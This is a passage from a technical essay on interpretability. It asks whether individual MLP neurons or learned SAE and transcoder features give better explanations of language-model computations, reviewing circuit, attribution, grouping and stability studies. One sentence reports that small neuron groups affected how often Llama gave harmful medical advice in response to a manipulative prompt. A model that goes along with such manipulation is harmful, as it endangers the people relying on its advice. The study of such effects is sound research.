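Curves are a favourable case, however, because they are common in images and the neurons that detect them are in fairly early layers, where polysemantic neurons are rarer. The same rule also works for curves at every angle, whereas no single rule gives the capital of every country. The circuit explains how the network detects a curve but not how it uses curves to recognise a dog, so it explains some neurons more than it explains the network's answers.

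### What separates the successes from the failures

The good explanations differ from the bad ones in what the researchers knew about the neurons, not in how many neurons there were. A single neuron was too few for sentiment, but two neurons have a clear and predictable role in keeping track of odd and even sums. For sentiment and facts, the researchers knew what a neuron's activation correlates with and that changing it has some effect. For curves and sums, they also knew how the neurons' outputs combine, so they could predict what the network would do if they changed or replaced the neurons.

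Both successes also concern a single, well-defined step. Detecting a curve or adding two numbers has a correct result that researchers can compare with the neurons' activity, and a few neurons perform most of the computation. "Knowing" that Ottawa is the capital of Canada means using that fact in many different ways, and there is no reason to expect one small set of neurons to be responsible for all of them.

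Neither success shows that a small set of neurons can explain a complete behaviour. The rest of InceptionV1 still has to turn detected curves into a classification, and Llama needs its other layers to process the question and output the month. A stricter test would ablate every neuron outside the proposed set and check whether the behaviour remains.

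## Circuits made of neurons in language models

Marks and colleagues ran this stricter test on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and neurons did badly. The task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model reads the start of a sentence and has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
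| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The researchers ranked the model's units by attribution score, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. Fewer than 100 SAE features preserved most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half of it. Ablating a few features destroyed the ability, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. People also rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

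This evidence for the comparative claim is weaker than it looks, because the feature circuits could include error terms, the parts of a layer's activity that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Each error term is a whole vector but counts as one unit, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. Removing the error terms from the residual stream (the running vector for each token, to which every block adds its output) severely damaged the feature circuits.

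Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any coordinate of the vectors inside the model, including block outputs and the residual stream, most of which have no privileged basis. The figure of 1,500 is therefore weak evidence about neurons in the sense used here.

Feature circuits were also hard to keep both short and complete. The researchers raised the threshold for including a unit to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, this left 86 units. Their labels describe a sensible procedure, in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, carries this information past the clause and promotes the matching verb forms. But the circuit's faithfulness score was only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

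### Looking inside the MLP block

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. They measured the behaviour as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. As before, they kept the units with the highest attribution scores and set the rest to their averages, for circuits of different sizes.

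Their first change was to use MLP activations as the neurons instead of MLP outputs. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The difference can be so large because a single neuron can affect every coordinate of its block's output. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 2 adds 2 × (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) = (1, −1, 1, −1) to that output. A circuit made of activations can keep this contribution by including one unit, while a circuit made of outputs has to include all four coordinates, and in Llama there are 4,096. Those coordinates also contain the contributions of every other neuron in the block, so including them brings in a lot of irrelevant activity.

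The attribution scores fit this account. Scores for MLP activations varied more than those for output coordinates and included more extreme values, so the top few made up more of the total. High-scoring activations also came from layers throughout the model, while high-scoring output coordinates came mostly from the last two layers.

### A better way to choose the neurons

With this change alone, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits to do as well. The remaining gap came from the attribution method, integrated gradients.

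The simplest attribution score, activation times gradient, fails when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose the output is min(v, 1), where v is the neuron's activation. If v is 3, a small change in v has no effect, so the gradient and the score are both 0. Yet setting v to 0 would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over all the values between a starting point $v'$ and the actual activation $v$:

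$$(v - v')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigl(v' + \alpha(v - v')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here $m$ is the measure of behaviour. If we start from 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that. The average gradient is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, as it should be. The search for knowledge neurons used this formula with a starting point of 0. For the agreement task, Arora and colleagues started from the neuron's activation on the partner sentence.

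A computer can only sample the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, the gradient is 1 at three of them, so the score is 0.9. In a deep network such errors can be much larger, and every extra point requires another backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients.

Arora and colleagues therefore switched to RelP, a method they had been developing at the same time as Jafari and colleagues, who published it in 2025. RelP needs only one backward pass. After the model runs as usual, RelP calculates the gradient by treating each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, which is the step's output divided by its input on that run. In the example, the nonlinear step turned 3 into 1, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 1/3 and also gives a score of 1.

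RelP needs an extra rule for Llama's neurons because each one multiplies two weighted sums. If the sums are 2 and 5, and the nonlinearity scales the first by 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 5 = 8.8. Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives two scores of 8.8, which total 17.6, twice the activation. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to 8.8. Without this rule, the total score would double along every path through an MLP block.

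RelP also holds attention weights fixed, so it gives a neuron no credit for changing which tokens the model attends to and could miss neurons that matter. But RelP only chooses the circuit. The researchers tested each circuit by running ablations on the original model, so a badly chosen circuit would have scored poorly.

With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness scores. This count includes a neuron once for each word where it matters. Neuron circuits did about as well as SAE circuits of the same size. In two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to SAE features. SAEs with more features did not do noticeably better.

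RelP improved circuits made of neurons more than circuits made of SAE features. It slightly improved the circuits made of features from MLP outputs, but not those made of features from the residual stream. The comparison between neurons and features therefore depends partly on the method for choosing them, and another method could change the result again. RelP also isn't clearly the best method for every kind of unit. On a benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLP blocks, its average error on Llama was 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method's.

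### What a perfect score leaves out

Such a circuit contains only MLP neurons, so the attention blocks keep running during the test. Nearly perfect scores for 200 neurons therefore don't mean that these neurons determine the verb by themselves.

The formula for faithfulness also subtracts the model's performance with every neuron set to its average. Suppose the full model gives the correct verb a logit 4 higher than the incorrect verb, and the difference is still 1 when all the neurons are set to their averages. A circuit that restores the difference to 4 has a faithfulness of (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1, even though the neurons contribute only 3 of the 4 logits. The score would still be 1 if they contributed only 1 of the 4. The result therefore shows that a small set of neurons can reproduce the contribution of all the neurons on this task, but it does not fully explain how the model performs the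 task.

A circuit also includes the connections between its neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them on each sentence. They scored each connection by how much of the receiving neuron's effect on the output came from the sending neuron. The best method counted only direct effects. If neuron A influences C only by changing B, this method records connections from A to B and from B to C, but not from A to C.

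Even so, it took about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. A person could read 200 labelled neurons but couldn't follow that many connections. Much of the explanation may lie in how the neurons combine, as with the clocks that Llama uses for addition.

### What the labels tell a reader

Arora and colleagues examined a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". Some of its neurons have understandable roles. At the subject and the word after it, neurons in the middle layers tend to represent whether the subject is singular or plural. At the last word, neurons in late layers represent whether the upcoming verb should be singular or plural. The researchers identified these roles by studying the texts that activated each neuron. The automatic labels from Choi and colleagues' method were often much less helpful.

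| Neuron | Pattern found by hand | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, no. 4140, positive | Plural nouns in several languages | Words indicating qualities or categories |
| Layer 19, no. 12056, negative | Plural subjects in English | Direct references to objects or concepts |
| Layer 19, no. 12056, positive | Plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese | The token "podem" |

The second neuron appears twice because its activation can be positive or negative, and each sign needs its own label. The word "podem" is Portuguese for "they can", so the last label correctly describes one word but not the pattern. Someone who read only the automatic labels might not realise that the circuit involves singular and plural.

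The labels were even less informative about addition. For every possible last digit of a sum, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose attribution scores clearly separated sums ending in that digit from other sums. One neuron's label concerns the word "and" before items in a list, but in 99.9% of comparisons the neuron had a higher score for a sum ending in 1 than for a sum ending in another digit.

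Such a label may be accurate for ordinary text, where the word "and" is far more common than sums ending in 1, but it misdescribes what the neuron does in this task. The 200 neurons therefore support only the claim that neurons can give a complete explanation. They match SAE features in number, but comparing the numbers does not test whether people can understand the neurons equally well.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

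Arora and colleagues explained how Llama works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To make the circuit readable, they reduced it to 23 neurons picked by hand. They based the explanation on a case study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who had traced the same question in a different model using a kind of transcoder. The 23 neurons fell into the same groups as the units in the earlier study.

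| Group | Neurons | Some of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | None listed separately |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The names of the groups are tidier than the labels of the neurons in them. A reader who saw only the labels "mainly Houston" and "words ending in 'un'" would not guess that these neurons help the model answer "Austin" to a question about Dallas. The researchers could see the connection because they already knew the question, the answer and the steps found in the other model.

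To test the groups, they steered the model by multiplying the activations of all the neurons in a group by the same number, between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state, as one would expect if the group represents Texas and other neurons look up the capital. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

The "state" group may matter little, or other neurons may do the same job and compensate when it changes. Either way, steering provides no evidence that this part of the explanation is needed.

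The other results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group. Multiplying an activation by −4 reverses its sign and quadruples its size, which may never happen on real inputs. This intervention shows that the neurons can change the answer, but not that the answer normally depends on them.

The researchers also made milder changes to a single neuron, the one with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. They multiplied its activation by numbers from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals, and in most cases they could make the model name the state instead of its capital. This neuron therefore has a large and consistent effect on the step from state to capital. Its label, which mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals, is also reasonably close to its role.

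### What is lost between 257 neurons and 23

Arora and colleagues kept only 23 of the 257 neurons that the automatic search had found, leaving out 91%. They chose neurons by label, not by the size of their effect, so the explanation leaves out any of the most important neurons that had obscure labels.

We can't tell how much less complete the set of 23 neurons is than the set of 257, because the paper gives no faithfulness score for either. Adding up the attribution scores of the 23 would not help, because a neuron in layer 6 may affect the output by activating one in layer 21, and both then get credit for the same effect. To find out, we would have to repeat the test from the agreement task, setting all the other neurons to their averages and checking whether the model still answers "Austin", first with the 257 and then with the 23.

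The 257 neurons also exclude 12 high-scoring ones that Arora and colleagues had already removed by hand. They removed these because the neurons were active in every dataset and at many positions, and so seemed to carry no information specific to the task. Removing them makes the explanation easier to read, but a neuron that is always active can still be essential. In a separate experiment on how the model infers a user's gender, seven of these neurons appear unlabelled among the results, and one has an average attribution score of 13.5% of the total.

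The measure of behaviour may be part of the reason. In the capitals task, the researchers attributed the sum of the model's five highest logits. A neuron that raises all five equally gets a high score but does not make "Austin" more likely than "Texas". Attributing the difference between those two logits, as in the agreement task, would have excluded such neurons without manual removal.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so by their own account they have not refuted the impossibility claim. They recommend better labels and a systematic way of grouping neurons.

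### Grouping neurons automatically

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues developed software that does both. It describes each neuron by an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers. One records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the most likely answers.

The usual way to explain a neuron is to look at the text just before the point where it is active. In Llama, this worked well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the preceding eight tokens became less and less sufficient to explain why a neuron was active.

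To decide whether two neurons belong together, the software compares their input lists and their output lists separately. Each comparison gives a similarity between −1 and 1. It sets negative values to 0 and combines the two similarities $a$ and $b$ as

$$\frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

If both similarities are 0.9, the result is 0.9. If the input similarity is 0.9 but the output similarity is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If the outputs are opposed, the result is 0. This matters because neurons that respond to the same words often push the answer in opposite directions, and a group containing both kinds would seem to have no effect.

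The software averages these results over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then sorts the neurons into groups. The researchers choose how many groups to use. On the capitals questions, with 64 groups, almost no pair of neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects on the answers, compared with between 10% and 23% of pairs under standard grouping methods. But the groups were not very distinct, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 means that neurons lie on the border between groups and 1 means that the groups are well separated.

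Language models then write up to 20 descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. The software scores these much as OpenAI scored GPT-4's labels, except that the predictions are about the group's profile. It keeps the best, and another model condenses the results into a short label.

The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's, using groups they had put together by hand for the Dallas question. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.77 for the software and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, it was 0.81 and 0.65. However, the software's descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, and a language model scored both sets.

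These correlations are much higher than those for neuron labels in earlier studies, but the tests are not comparable because these descriptions only have to predict what happens in a few dozen questions that are identical apart from the name of a city.

### How well the groups explain the answers

The researchers set the groups to zero one at a time, and some of the effects matched the groups' labels. Llama normally answers "Austin" to the Dallas question, with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" instead. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

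The groups can also explain why the model favours "Georgia" on the question whose correct answer is Atlanta. For most groups, ablation left "Georgia" well ahead, at roughly 60% to 80%. Ablating the group labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, 43.6% to 34.0%, which someone who knew the label could have predicted.

But most groups had little effect. Of the 25 groups that the researchers tested on the Dallas question, 22 left the probability of "Austin" at 94% or higher. For the sum 18 + 24, they divided the neurons into 256 groups, and removing or doubling any single group never changed the answer from 42. Removing a group labelled "correct even operand sums" still raised the probabilities of the odd numbers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, so the label was informative. A reader would have to combine many such groups to explain why the model outputs 42.

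The labels are not always reliable either. In Qwen3 32B, a larger model, the probability of the answer "Austin" fell to 1% without the group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals". The researchers describe this as a broad group for capitals, which its label does not suggest. For Llama, the paper labels the same group as suppressing "southern capitals" in one list and "major capitals" in another.

The same method found groups of 13 to 51 neurons that strongly affected how often Llama gave harmful medical advice in response to a manipulative prompt.

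### Whether a labelled group is still a neuron-based explanation

An explanation made of such groups is still neuron-based in that its parts are the model's own neurons, and anyone can check a group by ablating its neurons. It does not require another network to learn new directions, so it has no reconstruction error.

But each label describes a group of neurons. The software averages the neurons' profiles before describing the group, so a label that is true of the group may be false for many of its neurons. Labelled groups therefore do not refute the impossibility claim, but they might make it less important, since someone who wants to understand a model may not care whether the labels describe individual neurons or groups.

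The groups are also specific to a set of prompts. A neuron's profile on questions about capitals may be very different from its profile on sums, so it could share a group with different neurons in each task. Someone who learned the 64 groups for capitals would have to learn a new set for addition.

Sixty-four groups may not be a short explanation even of the capitals task, which has only 50 questions. Many of the labels name a single state or city, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" or "Alaska Anchorage". This may be accurate, because the model has to store each state's capital separately. But an explanation with a separate entry for each state is closer to a list of facts the model stores than to an account of how it computes its answers.

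### What templated tasks leave untested

In the agreement task, the circuit only has to convey whether the subject is singular or plural. Every sentence of a given kind has the same structure, so each word's role depends only on its position. Mean ablation therefore probably preserves much of the information the model uses to predict a verb. Two hundred neurons is a lot for choosing between two forms of a word, even if it may be a small number for a language model.

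Arora and colleagues tried to move closer to ordinary text by finding circuits without the partner sentences. They calculated each neuron's attribution using a baseline of zero instead of its activation on a partner sentence. MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. The method therefore doesn't require matched pairs, which researchers often don't have. But the sentences came from the same templates as before, and they still scored the circuits by the difference between the two verb forms, so the result doesn't show that a small circuit would work on varied text.

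In another experiment, on 54 questions about opposites in nine languages, the researchers found neurons for languages, for concepts such as "hot" and for attributes such as temperature, but none that consistently represented the relation "opposite of". A short list of labelled neurons would show what the question is about but leave out the operation the model has to perform.

All of these experiments also trace an answer back from a single token. To study what Llama infers about a user's gender, Arora and colleagues therefore had it fill in the "gender" field of an imaginary Wikipedia biography, so that the next token would be a word such as "Male". In an ordinary conversation, such an inference might influence many words without ever being written out, and the researchers note that it has no fixed position in the text where they could look for it.

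## Whether learned features do better than neurons

The learned features of SAEs and transcoders are the strongest alternatives to neurons, so if other units do better than neurons, these features should be the easiest way to show it. In Arora and colleagues' tests, neurons came close to SAE features on one narrow task, but the tests didn't compare how well people understand neurons and features.

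### The evidence for learned features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single MLP block of 512 neurons. One neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, so no short label could describe it. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion examples of the block's activations, and examined 4,096 features closely. Some responded to a single kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the features scored significantly higher than the neurons for interpretability in both human and automated analyses. This comparison is fair because the features and neurons describe the same activations, but the model is tiny.

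Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature responded to many kinds of error in computer code. When they set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message, so the feature's label describes both what activates it and what effect it has.

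They also checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons. For a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, they computed each feature's correlation with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They inspected some of the best matches by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the feature and the neuron.

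In a comparison of clarity, Claude 3 Opus labelled 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. It also rated how well the text that activated each unit fitted the unit's label, and the features again did better. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic labelling to many more SAEs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski cite it as further evidence that learned features score higher than neurons.

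These results support one part of the comparative claim, that learned features are more interpretable than neurons. The evidence is less direct for Claude 3 Sonnet than for the small model, because that model's features describe the residual stream while its neurons belong to MLP blocks. Templeton and colleagues also found that features matched their labels less well at weaker activations, and they had difficulty measuring how often a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label.

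### What learned features leave out

In Claude 3 Sonnet, each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity it describes, leaving up to 35% unexplained. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. A reader might therefore have to study hundreds of labels to understand the activity on one token, and would still miss part of it.

Enlarging the dictionary helps less than its size suggests, because many of the added features never activate. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 65% in the largest. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features activated.

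Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. A small dictionary might have one feature for boats, while a larger one has separate features for ferries, canoes and sailing boats. Each label is more precise, but an explanation of something about boats in general now needs three labels instead of one. There may be no correct dictionary size, since the right level of detail depends on the question.

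A related problem is absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. Suppose one feature responds to words that begin with S, and another to the word "snake". The SAE can use fewer active features if the "snake" feature also conveys the first letter and the general feature stays inactive on that word. The label "words that begin with S" then has an exception that a reader wouldn't expect.

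A dictionary's contents also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful description of a layer, but not a complete or universal list of the features the model uses. Neurons don't vary in this way, because they are part of the model.

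Finally, a feature that tracks a behaviour may not influence it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on four pairs of models and SAEs. In one example, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall pattern was similar. When ablating a feature had an effect, correlation-based predictions of its direction were correct in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for gradient-based predictions.

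The first range is below the 50% expected from random guessing partly because the correlation method uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. Neurons can also correlate with a behaviour without causing it, so this problem doesn't favour them. But it means a clear label is not enough for learned features either.

### Neurons on tests designed for learned features

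Researchers usually test SAEs against other SAEs. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on a model's own neurons, once using all the neurons and once keeping only the ten with the highest activations on each token. The table gives some of their results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

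| Units | Explained variance | Absorption (lower is better) | Concept detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.087 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder features | 0.64 | 0.025 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 1 | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.16 | 0.000 | 0.768 |
| Untrained network | 1 | 0.007 | 0.798 |

The absorption score rises when a simple concept is spread over several features. Concept detection measures how well a classifier can use the units to recognise properties such as sentiment in new text.

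All the neurons together explain 100% of the variance because nothing has been left out, so this isn't evidence of a good short explanation. Ten neurons explain only 16%, and are clearly too few to reconstruct this layer. The SAE explains much more, but the comparison isn't at equal size, since learned dictionaries often have more than ten features active at once.

Although the untrained control network has learned nothing, it has almost no absorption and detects concepts better than the ten strongest neurons do. A low absorption score therefore doesn't show that units are meaningful. The control's accuracy also makes the 0.827 for all neurons less impressive, and the SAE's 0.846 is not far above the control's score.

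On the other tests, including automatic labelling, Ye and colleagues found that neurons and SAE features scored similarly, with SAE features slightly ahead in some respects. When people inspected the units, finding ones that represented concepts was almost as easy among the neurons as among the SAE features. This contradicts the large gap in clarity that earlier work reported. However, finding good units in a layer is easier than explaining all the units that matter for a particular answer.

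Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons. They suggest that transcoders may invent features instead of translating the ones the model uses. But a feature with no such counterpart could also be a real combination of neurons.

### Transcoder features that closely match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski investigated what transcoder features correspond to in the original MLP block. A transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the block's output. A neuron also has an input and an output direction. In the models they studied, each sign of a neuron's activation has its own input direction, so they treated the two signs as separate units.

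They measure the match between two directions $a$ and $b$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder is similar to a neuron's input weights and its decoder is similar to the same neuron's output weights, with both similarities above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

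A similarity of 0.7 between a feature and a neuron is very unlikely to be chance. Gemma 3 4B's vectors have 2,560 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. But only 49% (0.7²) of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction, so a neuron feature can still differ considerably from its neuron.

Their activity is also similar but not identical. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron's activation to predict when its neuron feature was active. Given one token where the feature is active and one where it isn't, the neuron's activation is higher on the first about 98% of the time. But in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so it may describe a narrower range of cases.

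The researchers examined 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. This table shows five of them at a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary, later half of layers | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
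| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. They can therefore make up half of the features active on a typical token.

The main finding, that neuron features supply over half of the activations in late layers, depends on the choice of threshold and layers. With a threshold of 0.6, two-thirds of the way through each model, the share is above or close to half for most of the transcoders and reaches 82.8% in Gemma 3 27B. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the later half of the layers, the share is above half for only seven of the 13. In the earlier half, it ranges from 10% to 46%. The evidence that neurons are good units is therefore much stronger for late layers than for early ones, and it is weak for some models even in late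 layers.

### Replacing a layer with its strongest neurons

A transcoder can replace an MLP block while the rest of the model runs as usual. To use neurons the same way, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the $k$ strongest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, with $k$ usually between 32 and 128.

They measured the result in two ways. Reconstruction error is the share of the variance in the block's output that the replacement fails to reproduce. KL divergence measures how much the model's final predictions change. If the original model gives token $t$ a probability of $p(t)$ and the altered model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is

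$$\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two models' predictions are identical. If the original gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04.

Without adjustment, the strongest neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction of the output was less accurate than its average. The researchers think this is probably because Gemma 3 rescales the output of each MLP block, so a partial output ends up at the wrong scale.

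They then trained a matrix $W$ to correct the output. This lowered the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error was still higher. The same pattern appeared in other models. Transcoders therefore seem to reproduce some variation in the block's output that has little effect on the model's predictions, just as a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 can explain much of a layer's variance without affecting the output.

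The corrected model is still made of neurons. If $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $d_i$ is its output direction, then

$$W\sum_i a_i d_i = \sum_i a_i (W d_i)$$

The correction leaves the activations unchanged and gives each neuron a new output direction. Labels that describe what activates a neuron therefore remain valid, but labels that describe its effects might need to change.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair to transcoders. The researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which neurons then did better, and gave the transcoders no such correction. The result shows that a small set of active neurons carries enough information to reproduce most of the model's predictions, but not that neurons would still do better if transcoders had the same additional training.

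### Which features match what the layer computes

A good replacement for a layer should respond to changes in the input as the original does. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. For a transcoder, it is

$$J = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^{T}$$

where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder directions of feature $f$. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared this with the MLP block's own Jacobian, using the cosine similarity between the two matrices. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05. In late layers, the strongest neurons did as well as the full transcoder or better, without any learned correction.

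This can differ from reconstruction, for example in a block that copies 100 input numbers to 100 outputs when the inputs always equal one another in practice.

| Replacement | Output reconstructed | Similarity of Jacobians |
|---|---|---|
| One feature that copies the average input to every output | 100% | 0.1 |
| Ten features that each copy one input to its own output | 10% | 0.32 |

The averaging feature reproduces every output the block produces, but it would give the wrong output if one input changed by itself. The ten copying features leave out most of the output but compute the rest correctly. The Jacobian test therefore helps distinguish features that match the block's computation from those that only exploit patterns in its inputs, which was Apollo Research's worry.

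But the test considers only very small changes, while steering and ablation make large ones that can switch other units on or off. An averaging feature might also be the more useful description if the inputs always change together. A similarity of 0.3 is low for the transcoder as a whole, so matching it is not a demanding standard.

To find out which features depend on chance, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. They counted a feature as stable if a single feature in the other transcoder matched both its encoder and its decoder with a similarity above 0.7. The first three rows below are for transcoders that keep the 64 strongest features on each token (TopK). The last row is for one that keeps every feature above a learned threshold (JumpReLU).

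| Kind and size of dictionary | Stable features | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK, 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK, 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the smallest dictionary, 7,600 of the 9,800 stable features are neuron features. A dictionary about 30 times larger has only about twice as many stable features. This suggests that most of the features TopK transcoders reliably find are neuron features.

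However, the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP is too strong, given the JumpReLU result. Even if all 13,000 neuron features were stable, at least 54,000 stable features would not match a neuron. The researchers acknowledge these features but do not explain them.

Instability also doesn't prove that a feature is unreal. In another experiment, the researchers trained a second MLP block, with the same design and number of neurons, to imitate the original. It recovered only 72.6% of the original neurons, so training can miss units that exist. In the TopK transcoders, many features that don't match neurons also stayed close to their random starting directions, which may reflect the training method more than the model.

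### What happens in known circuits

Feucht and colleagues traced much of Llama's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features with similar effects and found 87 in the largest published dictionary they tried. Of these, 63 closely matched the neurons' output directions. Ablating all 87 features reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while ablating the 28 neurons reduced it to 23.6%. The neurons give the shorter explanation here, because a reader has to learn 28 units instead of 87.

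Ablating the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as a by-product of imperfect training. But ablating only the 63 closely matching features left accuracy at 75.2%. The other 24 therefore seem to act as a backup when those 63 are gone.

A second case is how a model tracks its position in a line of text to predict the next line break. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest position features followed the activity of a single neuron. But across the whole model, a looser criterion found 142 position features, and only 27 of them followed a single neuron's activity.

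### Where neurons do worse

Neurons did much worse than transcoder features at representing rare combinations of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished it from text containing only one of its words, then looked at the passage that activated each most. This passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and almost never for neurons.

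Neurons still carry information about the phrases. In each layer, eight neurons together detected them almost as well as eight transcoder features. One would expect this if the model represents a phrase with a small group of neurons, none of which has that phrase as its main meaning. A person could explain the group, but the phrase wouldn't appear in the neurons' individual labels.

The size of the transcoders' advantage depends on the training method. In Qwen 3 4B, the best features matched the phrase in 21.7% of cases with one method and only 2.6% with another, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B, which contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on each token, matching the phrase in 20.1% of cases. Most of the paper's evidence comes from ordinary models, so the comparison between transcoder features and neurons might turn out differently in models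 like Gemma 4 26B.

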